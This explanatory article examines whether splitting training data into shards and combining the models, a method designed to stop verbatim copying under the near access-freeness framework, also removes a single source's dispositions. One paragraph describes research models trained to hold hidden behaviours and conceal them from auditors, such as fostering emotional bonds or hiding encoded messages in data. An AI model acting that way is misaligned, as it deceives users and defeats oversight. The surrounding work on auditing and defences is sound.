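# Can training on separate data shards and combining the models remove a single source's dispositions, as it limits memorization?

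## Copied passages, inherited dispositions and models trained on separate data

In sharded training, a developer splits the training data into non-overlapping shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs by a fixed rule. Early applications protected private records and made data easier to delete. Since 2023, researchers have also used the method to address a copyright problem that arises because generative models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text word for word. If a novel appears in only one shard, only the model trained on that shard can reproduce it. A rule that allows only text to which every model assigns a reasonably high probability should therefore prevent the copying.

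A model can pick up dispositions as well as memorized text from a single source of training data, such as an author, a vendor, a website or another model. A disposition is a tendency that shows across many different answers, such as a value, a preference, a quirk or a goal. Companies that adapt a model to some task often buy data from several vendors, and the people who build such datasets can miss properties that shape a model's behavior, as Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defense via Consensus*. The question is whether training on separate shards and combining the models, which limits memorization, also keeps one source's dispositions out of the combined model.

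### Next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

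The probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that if every token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token passage has a probability of about 0.5% and a 100-token passage has a probability of 0.0027%.

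Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller, chosen dataset. In sharded fine-tuning, all the separate models start from the same base model. The effect a user can observe is a change in next-token probabilities, and how many of them change depends a lot on the method. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which here rewarded answers a program could check. On competition mathematics, the probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of token positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under another. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed the probabilities at many more positions throughout the response.

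Changing even a few tokens can have a large effect. When the team let the base model write and swapped in the trained model's choice at a small fraction of tokens, accuracy rose step by step toward the trained model's level. These results are about mathematics, so we can't infer from them how a political lean or a goal would be spread over tokens. But they make it plausible that a trained-in tendency can sit in a minority of word choices while most of the text looks unchanged.

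### A memorized passage and a disposition

A memorized passage is a long, specific output that a model can produce because the passage was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues tested for this by giving a model 50 tokens of a book and computing the probability that it would produce the exact next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was above 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 30B reached 35%, so a user would need fewer than three attempts on average to get it verbatim. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, but most models had not memorized most books.

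In the same test on a novel published after the Llama models' training ended, the most likely of about 62,000 passages, excluding boilerplate and popular quotations, had odds of about 1 in 10 quadrillion of being generated verbatim. So if a model reproduces a long passage verbatim even once, that is, for practical purposes, proof that the text was somewhere in its training data.

Dispositions take much longer to notice than copied passages. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. One goblin in one answer is harmless, but the habit became visible in word counts, with use of "goblin" in ChatGPT up 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

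Fine-tuning can shift a model's values, such as its political lean. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, collected 200 survey questions on which the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans differ. They fine-tuned models on mixtures running from all one party's answers to all the other's, in steps of ten percentage points, and counted how often each model's answers matched each side. On reworded versions of questions in the training data, the models leaned further than the mixture did. On questions the training data did not cover, the lean shifted in the same direction but by less. Either party's answer to a survey question is an ordinary thing to say, so the lean can't be identified from any single reply.

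Implanted goals can be harder still to spot. "Goal" here means a direction that shows in a model's behavior, whatever happens inside the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess it. One of the behaviors is steering conversations toward an emotional bond with the user, which could pass for friendliness in any single conversation. An automated investigator with ordinary chat access named the hidden behavior in 35.5% of its runs, and the best extra tool raised that to 58%. If auditors miss this much when they know something is there, a method that needs no description of the unwanted trait is attractive.

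Passages and dispositions overlap somewhat. Another of the 14 behaviors is to slip messages about AI welfare, encoded as character codes, into synthetic training data, and this tendency produces fairly recognizable text. A diffuse disposition is a harder case because it has no fixed text and slightly shifts the odds of many ordinary answers.

### Total variation, overlap and bits

To calculate the difference exactly, suppose two models are asked how a town should spend a budget surplus, and only three answers are possible.

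| Answer | Model A | Model B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Roads | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A tax cut | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The total variation distance between the models is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. It is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn A into B. The overlap is the probability the models share, which is the sum of the last column, 0.8. For two models, the overlap equals one minus the total variation distance. For three or more, the overlap is still the sum of the smallest probabilities assigned to each answer.

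Bits measure how far apart the two models' probabilities are for a particular answer. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities, so a doubling is one bit and a factor of 1,000 is about ten. On "parks", A is log₂(0.5 / 0.3) ≈ 0.74 bits above B.

The same measures can be applied to a memorized passage, with the two figures from the book experiments standing in for the models' probabilities. Model A recites the passage with probability 35%, and model B, which never saw it, produces it with probability 1 in 10 quadrillion. The total variation distance is then at least 0.35, not very different from the 0.2 for the lean toward parks. In bits the two cases are much further apart, at about 52 for the passage and 0.74 for the lean.

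Detecting a disposition takes many answers because each one carries little evidence. Using the same numbers, a reply from A to the budget question provides, on average, about 0.13 bits of evidence that it came from A rather than B. It takes about 80 independent replies to gather ten bits, or odds of roughly 1,000 to 1. A single recital of the passage provides five times that much evidence.

### Split the data, train apart, keep the agreement

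*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) describes how to limit copying of protected works by training models on separate shards and combining them. The developer divides the data so that each protected work falls into a single shard, then trains one model per shard. For every prompt, a combination rule turns the models' probabilities into one distribution that favors outputs that all of them give high probability. The minimum rule, for instance, gives each output the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, then rescales the results to sum to one. The method aims to guarantee near access-freeness, which roughly means that the combined model's output distribution stays within a set number of bits of that of a model trained without the protected work.

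Copyright protects a particular expression but not ideas or style, so Vyas and colleagues aim to protect each single artwork rather than an artist's collected works. By their account, a model may learn a painter's style from the collected works as long as it doesn't copy any one picture. A disposition seems much more like a style than a single picture. The method might still remove dispositions, since a method can do more than its designers intended, but a proof about copying doesn't automatically apply to them.

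This approach has two well-known predecessors. One is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues described in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). They trained separate "teacher" models on disjoint sets of sensitive records and had them vote on labels for public data, adding random noise to the vote counts. A "student" model learned from those noisy votes without access to the records, so no single teacher could determine what it learned.

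*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) presents SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training, a method for handling people's requests to delete their data. It keeps each record in one shard and trains a separate model on each shard, so a deletion request means retraining only one model. The models' answers are combined, in the simplest version by majority vote.

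*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of work on deletion. It lets each data owner separately train a module of a language model alongside a frozen public model, and anyone running the system can leave a module out without retraining. But someone has to decide which source to drop. A rule based on agreement doesn't require that decision, which makes it appealing when nobody has noticed the trait.

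Sharding also reduces accuracy, and the loss grows with the number of shards, because each model sees only a fraction of the data and can't learn from combining examples in different shards (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023, *SAFE*).

### One source, a few sources, or all of them

A developer trains one model on each shard and combines them by agreement. If a single model trained on all the data would show some disposition, does the combined model show it less, and if so, as little as a model never trained on the offending data?

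The answer depends on how many of the separate models carry the trait. This can be counted using Narang and colleagues' definition, in which a source supports a behavior if fine-tuning on its data raises the rate of that behavior above the base model's. The developer knows which data came from which source, but not which sources are reliable or how many support the behavior.

The count is also useful only if the data is divided into shards by source. If a developer assigns examples to shards at random, every shard gets some from each large vendor, and one vendor's quirk can appear in all the models. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping works by content or authorship for much the same reason.

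The nearest parallel to the novel that only one model has read is a trait that comes from one source with its own shard. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins shows how such a trait can be recognized and how it can spread beyond its source. Responses in the "Nerdy" personality setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. This concentration suggests a single source, since a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training that personality, which is a training signal rather than a dataset. But mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the setting, and outputs with goblins appeared among the examples for training a later model, so the trait had more than one route into that model.

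When a few sources carry the trait, some of the models will have it and others won't. Whether the trait survives will then depend largely on if the combination rule requires unanimity or a majority. Efforts to prevent copyright infringement face the same problem. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) observe in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* that excerpts, quotations and fan fiction are so common online that nobody can completely isolate everything derived from a given work. For example, Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still complete a few passages of one. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

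The remaining possibility is that every shard carries the trait, for example because the attitude is common across the web or because all the vendors generated their data with the same model. Narang and colleagues base their method on the assumption that more sources teach the skill the developer wants than teach any one unwanted behavior. That assumption is false if every source teaches the unwanted disposition.

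## Near access-freeness: the original copyright construction

To win a copyright case in the United States and many other countries, the owner of a work has to prove that the defendant had access to it and that the two works are substantially similar. The US Supreme Court once gave the example of two poets who know nothing of each other and happen to write the same poem; neither infringes, because neither has copied. Vyas and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test for generative models by comparing a model's outputs with those of a second model trained without the work. If both would produce a given text about equally often, any resemblance to the work is a coincidence.

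### The definition and the safe model

A "safe function" assigns to each protected work C a comparison model whose training data did not include C. "Safe" has only this meaning here, and a safe model may be biased, wrong or dangerous in any other way. A model p is k-near access-free on a prompt x if, for every protected work in the training data,

Δ( p(· | x) ‖ safe(· | x) ) ≤ k

where Δ measures, in bits, how far p's distribution over answers lies from that of the safe model for the work. If the same k is enough for every prompt, the model is k-NAF. At k = 0 it behaves exactly like the safe model.

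Vyas and colleagues mainly use two versions of Δ. The maximum divergence is the largest value of log₂(p(y | x) / safe(y | x)) over all the answers y that p can give. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the same log ratio over answers drawn from p. In the town budget example, with A as p and B as the safe model, the maximum divergence is 0.74 bits and the KL divergence is about 0.13 bits. A cap on the maximum divergence limits the log ratio for every answer, while a cap on the KL divergence limits only the average, so the log ratio for a rare answer can exceed it.

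Leave-one-out is the most literal way to get a safe model. The developer removes C and everything that contains it, then trains again. This takes a separate training run for each protected work, which is impractical for a dataset with millions of them. Sharded-safe, which Vyas and colleagues propose, takes only two runs. The developer splits the data into two shards and trains q₁ on one and q₂ on the other. A work that occurs only once lies in one shard, so the model trained on the other shard is safe for it. The developer could also train a safe model on a small "golden dataset" of carefully checked, licensed material, or only on data older than the work.

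These choices all serve much the same purpose for a novel, but they differ a great deal for a disposition. Suppose the data contain 200 essays by one columnist. The leave-one-out safe model for any one essay has trained on the other 199 and has most likely picked up the columnist's outlook. A model with the same outlook can then be k-NAF with k close to zero. Sharding by author avoids this problem, because one of the two models has trained on none of the essays. A developer could even let C stand for everything a source contributed, since the mathematics doesn't require C to be a single work, but the resulting guarantee applies less well to a source than to a single work.

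### The event bound

Let E be any set of outputs, such as all texts substantially similar to a certain novel. If p is k-NAF under the maximum divergence, then

p(E | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(E | x)

By definition, log₂(p(y | x) / safe(y | x)) is at most k for every answer y, so p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(y | x). Adding up this inequality over all answers in E gives the bound. The bound holds for any set of outputs a court might choose, so the proof doesn't require a definition of "substantially similar".

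The bound is strong because its last factor, the safe model's probability of producing the passage, is tiny. Suppose that probability is 1 in 10 quadrillion, as in the book experiments. If k is 10, the factor 2ᵏ is about 1,000, and the combined model produces the passage with a probability of at most about 1 in 10 trillion. If k is 30, the factor is about a billion, and the limit is still only about 1 in 10 million. The limit is even lower for longer passages, provided k doesn't grow as fast as the safe model's probability shrinks. In his blog post about the work, *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Barak (2023) calls an accidental copy by the safe model a "monkeys on a typewriter" event.

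Under the KL divergence the bound needs an extra condition, because an average can hide large values. Suppose the log ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average except with probability δ. Then

p(E | x) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) × safe(E | x) + δ

which is useful only if δ is tiny as well.

The safe model's probability of producing a protected work isn't always small. If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it back, even the safe model will print it. Vyas and colleagues accept this because nobody would blame a word processor for containing text that a user pasted into it. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) says we can expect a tiny probability if neither the safe model nor the prompt depends on the work. Cohen also proves that users can extract protected text from a NAF model over many prompts, which a bound on one prompt doesn't rule out.

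The safe model gives the behavior behind a disposition a large probability even on an ordinary prompt. Model B, which has no connection with the source of A's lean, still recommends parks 30% of the time. With k at 1 bit, the event bound allows the combined model to recommend them 60% of the time, which is more than the 50% of A with its full lean. The bound doesn't limit this preference at all until k falls below 0.74 bits, and ruling out even half of the lean takes a k of about 0.4, whereas 30 bits was still low enough for the passage.

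Combining the models may still affect the lean even if the guarantee is weak, since a rule can do better than its bound. The size of that effect has to be calculated separately because the copyright theorem doesn't give it.

### CP-Δ and its two combination rules

The basic algorithm is CP-Δ, where CP stands for copy protection. The developer removes duplicates from the data and trains q₁ and q₂ as in sharded-safe. For each prompt, the combined model then uses one of two rules:

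minimum rule: p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z

geometric rule: p(y | x) = √(q₁(y | x) × q₂(y | x)) / Z

Z is the normalizing constant, the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

For the minimum rule, Z is the overlap of the two models, which equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between them. For any answer, |q₁ − q₂| equals q₁ + q₂ − 2 min{q₁, q₂}. Summing over all answers gives 2 − 2Z, and TV is half of that sum.

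The NAF guarantee takes one more line. The minimum is never larger than either model's probability, so p(y | x) ≤ q₁(y | x) / Z and p(y | x) ≤ q₂(y | x) / Z. Whichever of the two is the safe model for a given work, the log ratio is at most log₂(1/Z), and therefore

k ≤ −log₂(1 − TV)

Under this formula, k stays small even when the two models disagree a lot. It is at most 1 bit when the total variation distance is 0.5, 3.3 bits at 0.9, and 10 bits at 0.999. Two models that share only a thousandth of their probability mass can therefore still give a combined model that is very unlikely to recite the passage from the book experiments.

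The geometric rule has a similar bound for the KL divergence. Its normalizing constant Z equals 1 − H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, which also ranges from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions with no overlap. The KL divergences of p from q₁ and from q₂ add up to 2 log₂(1/Z). Neither can be negative, so the larger is at most their sum, which gives k ≤ −2 log₂(1 − H²).

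In the book experiments, the two probabilities for a memorized passage were 35% and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The minimum rule gives the passage a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion before rescaling. The geometric rule gives it about 1 in 170 million, which is far higher but still very small.

In their Example 3.2, Vyas and colleagues illustrate the construction with a dataset that contains two protected texts, C₁ and C₂, one in each shard. Each model outputs the protected text from its own shard half the time. Otherwise, it draws from a distribution of ordinary text, which is the same for both models and never produces C₁ or C₂.

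| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All ordinary text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combined model emits neither protected text. The geometric rule gives the same result, because the geometric mean of 0.5 and 0 is also 0. Every ordinary text is now twice as likely as it was under either model, so the combined model lies exactly 1 bit from both. The formula for the minimum rule gives −log₂(0.5) = 1, so that bound is exact here. (Vyas and colleagues describe it as loose by a factor of two. That is true only of the geometric rule, whose formula gives 2 bits.)

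Barak pictures a memorized work as a spike in the model's distribution. Models trained on separate data have spikes in different places, and combining the models flattens the spikes. In Example 3.2, the two models differ only in their spikes and assign the same probabilities to all ordinary text. A diffuse disposition would be a difference in those ordinary probabilities, and the example has no such difference. So the most persuasive illustration of the method is not evidence about whether combining models removes dispositions.

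The minimum rule also guarantees that the combined model is never further from q₁ or q₂, in total variation, than they are from each other, which limits any loss of quality. Vyas and colleagues imagine two models that differ by 0.01, only because each has a 1% chance of reciting something from its own shard. The combined model stays within 1% of both and almost never copies. This is close to ideal for copyright, because a 1% loss of quality is tolerable and infringing in 1% of answers probably isn't. The guarantee is less helpful for a diffuse disposition. If a source shifts a model's answers only slightly, the same bound keeps the combined model close to both the model that has the disposition and the one that doesn't.

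### Habits of omission

NAF limits how much more likely an output can become, but not how much less likely. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) contrast this with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result of training in either direction. They think a one-sided limit suits copyright better, because failing to reproduce a work doesn't infringe it.

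Some dispositions are tendencies to avoid something, though, and combining the models can preserve them, because a rule that removes a novel only one model has memorized also removes a recommendation only one model often makes. Suppose one model, trained on a vendor's data, recommends a rival's product in 0.1% of answers, while the other recommends it in 30%. The combined model recommends it in about 0.14% of answers under the minimum rule and about 2% under the geometric rule. It inherits nearly all of the vendor's bias, even though under the minimum rule it stays within about half a bit of the unbiased model.

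### Works that occur more than once

The two-shard version assumes that each protected work appears in only one training item. If a work can appear in up to m items, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 shards. At least one shard then has no copy of the work, so the model trained on it is a safe model for that work. The minimum rule takes the lowest of the m + 1 models' probabilities, and k is still at most −log₂ Z. The geometric rule's bound becomes −(m + 1) log₂ Z, which weakens as the number of shards grows.

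Separate training helps only if at least one model has not trained on the work, which is difficult to ensure because finding all the copies is hard in practice. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make three production models from different providers recite copyrighted books. The share of each book that could be extracted was strongly correlated between the models (coefficients of 0.90 or more), and 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3 or LibGen, two large collections of digitized books. Despite their different architectures and training procedures, the models memorized much the same passages, most likely because they had trained on the same books. A rule for combining these three models would not filter out those passages, because the models agree on them.

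The same counting works for a disposition. If at most three vendors carry a quirk and the developer puts each vendor's data in only one shard, four shards are enough to leave at least one model without the quirk. But the developer needs to know how many vendors could carry it. Software can search a dataset for repeated text, but that search can miss a shared attitude because two vendors can express it without having a sentence in common.

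### CP-k: draw an answer, then check it

CP-Δ is hard to apply to whole answers, because computing Z means adding up probabilities over every possible text. CP-k avoids this sum, and it also lets the developer use a model trained on all the data and choose how strict the check should be. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains a full model p on everything and the shard models q₁ and q₂ on their halves.
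2. For a prompt x, the full model generates a complete answer y.
3. The software computes log₂(p(y | x) / q₁(y | x)) and log₂(p(y | x) / q₂(y | x)).
4. If neither value is above the threshold k, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the software discards it and goes back to step 2.

The same passage has a log ratio of about 52 bits and would fail any threshold below that, while the lean toward parks, at 0.74 bits, would pass any threshold of 1 bit or more.

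The threshold is not quite the final guarantee. Let ν be the acceptance rate, the chance that a drawn answer passes the check. Discarding the rejected answers makes the accepted ones more likely by a factor of 1/ν, so the combined model is NAF with

k + log₂(1/ν)

bits. It also lies within 1 − ν of the full model in total variation, and it needs 1/ν draws per answer on average.

Lowering the threshold rejects more answers, which can weaken the guarantee. A threshold of 10 bits that accepts half of all answers gives a guarantee of 11 bits. If the developer lowers the threshold to 2 bits and only one answer in a thousand passes, the guarantee is about 12 bits, and each accepted answer takes about a thousand draws. As a rule of thumb, Vyas and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the median log ratio, so that half of the answers pass and the guarantee is 1 bit above the threshold. If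 the shard models have no answer in common, no distribution is within a finite number of bits of both, so no method can give a finite guarantee.

Chen and colleagues encountered this limit with a small next-word model trained on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. With the threshold set to 1.0, most values of k were still above 1.0. They conclude that the distance between the shard models, rather than the threshold, ultimately determines the guarantee.

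A smoothed version of CP-k accepts answers above the threshold with a probability that falls gradually as the log ratio rises, instead of rejecting them all. If the developer uses q₁ as the full model and sets the threshold to zero, this version gives exactly the same distribution as the minimum rule.

### The 2023 experiments and later tests

In 2023, Vyas and colleagues tested the algorithms on images and on text, using models that were small even then. They describe both experiments as proofs of concept.

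For the image experiment, they used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images, and a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. To make the models memorize, they added many copies of two further images, about 2% of the training set in total, and put each image's copies in a separate shard. The full model reproduced both images, and each shard model reproduced the one in its own shard. They applied CP-k with a threshold of 500 bits. None of 2,000 images from the combined model was a copy of either image, judged by eye and by pixel distance. The acceptance rate was 96.5%.

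The log ratios fell into two separate clusters. The higher cluster contained only copies and the lower one only ordinary pictures, so a threshold between them removed all the copies and nothing else. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method can be precise, but it depends on the gap between the clusters, and we have no reason to expect such a gap when a source has shifted many outputs slightly.

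Vyas and colleagues argue that an allowance of 500 bits still makes exact copying very unlikely. They estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 image carries about 7,680 bits of information, so a model trained without it would produce that exact image with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. Even multiplied by 2⁵⁰¹, this is below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. The estimate assumes that the diffusion model matches the data well, and it covers only exact copies. A disposition can take far fewer bits. An image model that drew every doctor as a man, where the safe model draws half of them as women, would differ from it by 1 bit per picture.

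The text experiment used pairs of language models, with the two models in each pair trained on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web pages. It applied both rules of CP-Δ one token at a time. The loss in the table is the average surprise at the real next token, so lower is better. The percentages compare k with the entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next token.

| | 350 million parameters | 125 million parameters |
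|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original models | 3.20 | 3.87 |
| Loss with the minimum rule | 3.16 | 3.78 |
| Loss with the geometric rule | 3.13 | 3.70 |
| Average k per token, minimum rule | 0.228 (7%) | 0.508 (13%) |
| Average k per token, geometric rule | 0.058 (1.7%) | 0.166 (4.5%) |

Combining the models improved the predictions slightly, probably because averaging two models cancels some of their errors. This improvement is relative to models trained on one part of the data, not a single model trained on both. The experiment measured the quality of the models and the size of k, and the protection is calculated from these. It didn't check whether any model reproduced protected text. Over 50 tokens, the larger models' allowance under the minimum rule totals about 11 bits, and the safe model's uncertainty totals about 161 bits. If every token were close to the average, the chance of copying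 a given 50-token passage would be around 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Vyas and colleagues say that such assumptions won't strictly hold.

Chen and colleagues ran the missing test in 2024. They repeated 600 training samples 40 times each, gave the models the first ten tokens of a sample, and measured how far the continuation was from the original. Applying CP-Δ token by token produced continuations that were clearly further from the originals. In another test, with GPT-2 fine-tuned on medical abstracts, k grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

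That growth does little harm to the copyright guarantee, because the safe model's probability of reciting a passage also falls with every token. Its probability of showing a disposition doesn't fall in the same way. At 0.228 bits per token, a 300-token answer has an allowance of 68 bits, whereas ten bits were enough to identify A's lean. The allowance is an upper limit, and the combined model may use little of it, but a guarantee that permits 68 bits per answer can't by itself prevent a lean.

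NAF remains in use. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, apply it to large models without sharding. Following the golden-dataset idea, they train a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters only on openly licensed text. At each token they take a weighted geometric mean of this model and a large ordinary one, Llama 3.1 70B, and choose the weights so that the result diverges from the safe model by no more than a budget of bits. Unused budget carries forward to later tokens, and the total for an answer can't exceed a fixed K.

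The tests used passages from 16 copyrighted novels and prompts for biographies. At settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the large model and the safe one, the best share of correct claims in the biographies was 53%, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. So a budget small enough to prevent most copying still allowed many facts that the safe model didn't know. It would very likely allow a disposition too, because favoring one ordinary answer over another uses less than one bit of the budget, while producing a name or date that the safe model would hardly ever produce uses many.

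He et al. also found that very large differences between the two models at single tokens were much more common after passages from the novels than after prompts for new stories or biographies. Their method relies on this signal. They suggest that the same mechanism could hold a powerful model close to any trusted reference, for instance to enforce a safety policy. A disposition that showed up as a few extreme word choices might well trigger the mechanism. One that made small differences at many tokens would use up the budget slowly, and the rule that carries unused budget forward would leave more room for it.

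### Ideas, style and a few bits

Style is not the only thing copyright leaves unprotected. Nobody can copyright methods, concepts, principles or facts either, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*. Cohen notes that a cookbook's text and pictures may be protected, but the way to cook the dish is not. Vyas and colleagues built this distinction between an idea and its expression into their method by choosing C to be about as large as a single model output.

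Copyright does not protect a disposition, any more than it protects an idea or a style, because a disposition can appear in many answers that share no sentence. A model that picks up an author's outlook without reproducing any of the author's sentences does not infringe copyright, so an algorithm that allows this is working as intended.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues go further and argue that copyright law is meant to let later authors build on the ideas in protected works, so a good definition of copying must allow a work to influence a model strongly. They criticize both NAF and differential privacy for trying to limit influence. Someone worried about a source's values has the opposite concern and wants less influence even where no text is copied. But the model also gains the source's useful knowledge through that influence.

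The legal treatment of style might change. The US Copyright Office suggests in a report that imitating a creator's style can hurt the creator's market even when the output isn't substantially similar to any one work. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes in *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* that this view appears neither in the Copyright Act nor in controlling case law. Even if courts adopted it, the NAF guarantee would not extend to style. A model that has never trained on a certain painter's work may still produce something in a similar style fairly often, and the event bound is strong only when such a model would almost never do so.

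Vyas and colleagues also accept that a few bits of a work may leak into the output, because copyright requires a minimum amount of content. The US Copyright Office, for example, won't register names, titles or slogans because they contain too little authorship. Privacy differs because a single bit, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, does harm when disclosed, however the sentence is worded. Dispositions are like the diagnosis, since which of two parties a model favors is also one bit and matters in any wording.

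## CP-Fuse: combining models that have memorized their training data

In practice, developers apply CP-Δ one token at a time, which greatly weakens its protection under the geometric rule. Suppose model 1 has memorized a passage and gives each next token a probability of 99.9%, while model 2, which never saw the passage, gives it 1%. Suppose also that both models divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. The geometric mean for the passage's token is about 10%. But model 1 leaves almost nothing for any other token, so the geometric means of all the others add up to only about 3%. After rescaling, the passage's token has a probability of 76%. Because the rule rescales each token's probabilities separately, the penalty for following model 1 never builds up, and software that always picks the most probable token will reproduce the whole passage.

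*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, proposes a rule called CP-Fuse. Like CP-Δ, CP-Fuse combines two models trained on separate protected material, but at each token it adjusts how much weight each model gets, based on how probable the text so far is under each model.

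### Weights that depend on the text so far

Let p* be a candidate distribution for the next token and p the combined model. For each of the two models, CP-Fuse computes

KL(p* ‖ pᵢ) + log₂( p(text so far) / pᵢ(text so far) )

The KL term measures how far the next token would depart from model i, and the log ratio measures how far the text has departed from it already. CP-Fuse picks the p* that makes the larger of the two totals as small as possible. Abad and colleagues prove that the best p* always has the form

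p*(token) = p₁(token)^α × p₂(token)^β / Z

so the software only has to try a grid of values for α and β. Fixing both at ½ gives the geometric rule.

The paper also proves that CP-Fuse has a "balancing property". Suppose the text so far is more probable under model 1, and call the difference in bits model 1's lead. CP-Fuse then either chooses the next token's distribution so that, on average, the extended text is equally probable under both models, or draws the next token from model 2 alone. This is because the best p* either makes the two totals equal or is simply one of the models, and it can't be model 1, because model 2's total is already larger and switching to model 2 would reduce it. The formula also implies that CP-Fuse uses model 2 alone once the lead reaches KL(p₂ ‖ p₁) for the next token.

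In the example, that threshold is about 9.8 bits, and each token of the passage adds 6.6 bits to model 1's lead. The table shows the probability of the passage's next token, given that all the earlier ones have appeared.

| Token of the passage | Geometric rule | CP-Fuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 60% |
| 2 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 and later | 76% | 1% |

One model can continue a passage on its own for a token or two, but after that the other model must also assign the next token a high probability.

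The balancing property falls short of a NAF guarantee because it doesn't give a value for k. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that CP-Fuse has no formal guarantee and that the worst outputs might still contain long verbatim passages. In an earlier workshop paper, *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), they were also unsure how meaningful NAF guarantees are under greedy decoding or sampling.

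A guarantee in terms of KL divergence might not help much anyway. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) proves that if the safe model gives a passage probability p, a KL cap of half of log2(1/p) bits still allows a model to output the passage about half the time. For a passage with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, that cap is about 27 bits. A 27-bit cap on the maximum divergence would still make the passage very unlikely.

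### Tests on overfitted models

To make the test hard, Abad and colleagues took two non-overlapping sets of 3,000 samples from each dataset and fine-tuned a separate model on each set for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, which is enough to memorize much of it. They used StarCoder 7B for code and Llama 2 7B for text. They gave the models the beginnings of training samples and measured the longest run of characters that matched the original. The table shows the average length for the 5% of samples with the longest matches, for the first and second set.

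| | Python code | Math abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the sample | 1,470 / 1,394 | 1,398 / 1,571 | 1,316 / 1,142 |
| Model trained on the other set | 43 / 45 | 42 / 31 | 26 / 23 |
| Geometric rule (CP-Δ) | 273 / 285 | 342 / 163 | 37 / 31 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 / 68 | 56 / 49 | 28 / 26 |

The row for the other set is the natural baseline, because those models can match the text only by coincidence or common phrasing. CP-Fuse comes close to that baseline everywhere. CP-Δ's matching runs were three to six times longer than CP-Fuse's on code and abstracts, but nearly the same length on stories. The longest match in the abstracts was 73 characters for CP-Fuse and over 500 for CP-Δ.

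The gap is also smaller when the models are fine-tuned less. When Abad and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the code models after three epochs, the models alone copied runs of about 150 characters, CP-Δ copied runs of 59 to 70, and CP-Fuse copied runs of about 45. This fits the arithmetic above, where the geometric rule fails because one model is almost certain of the next token.

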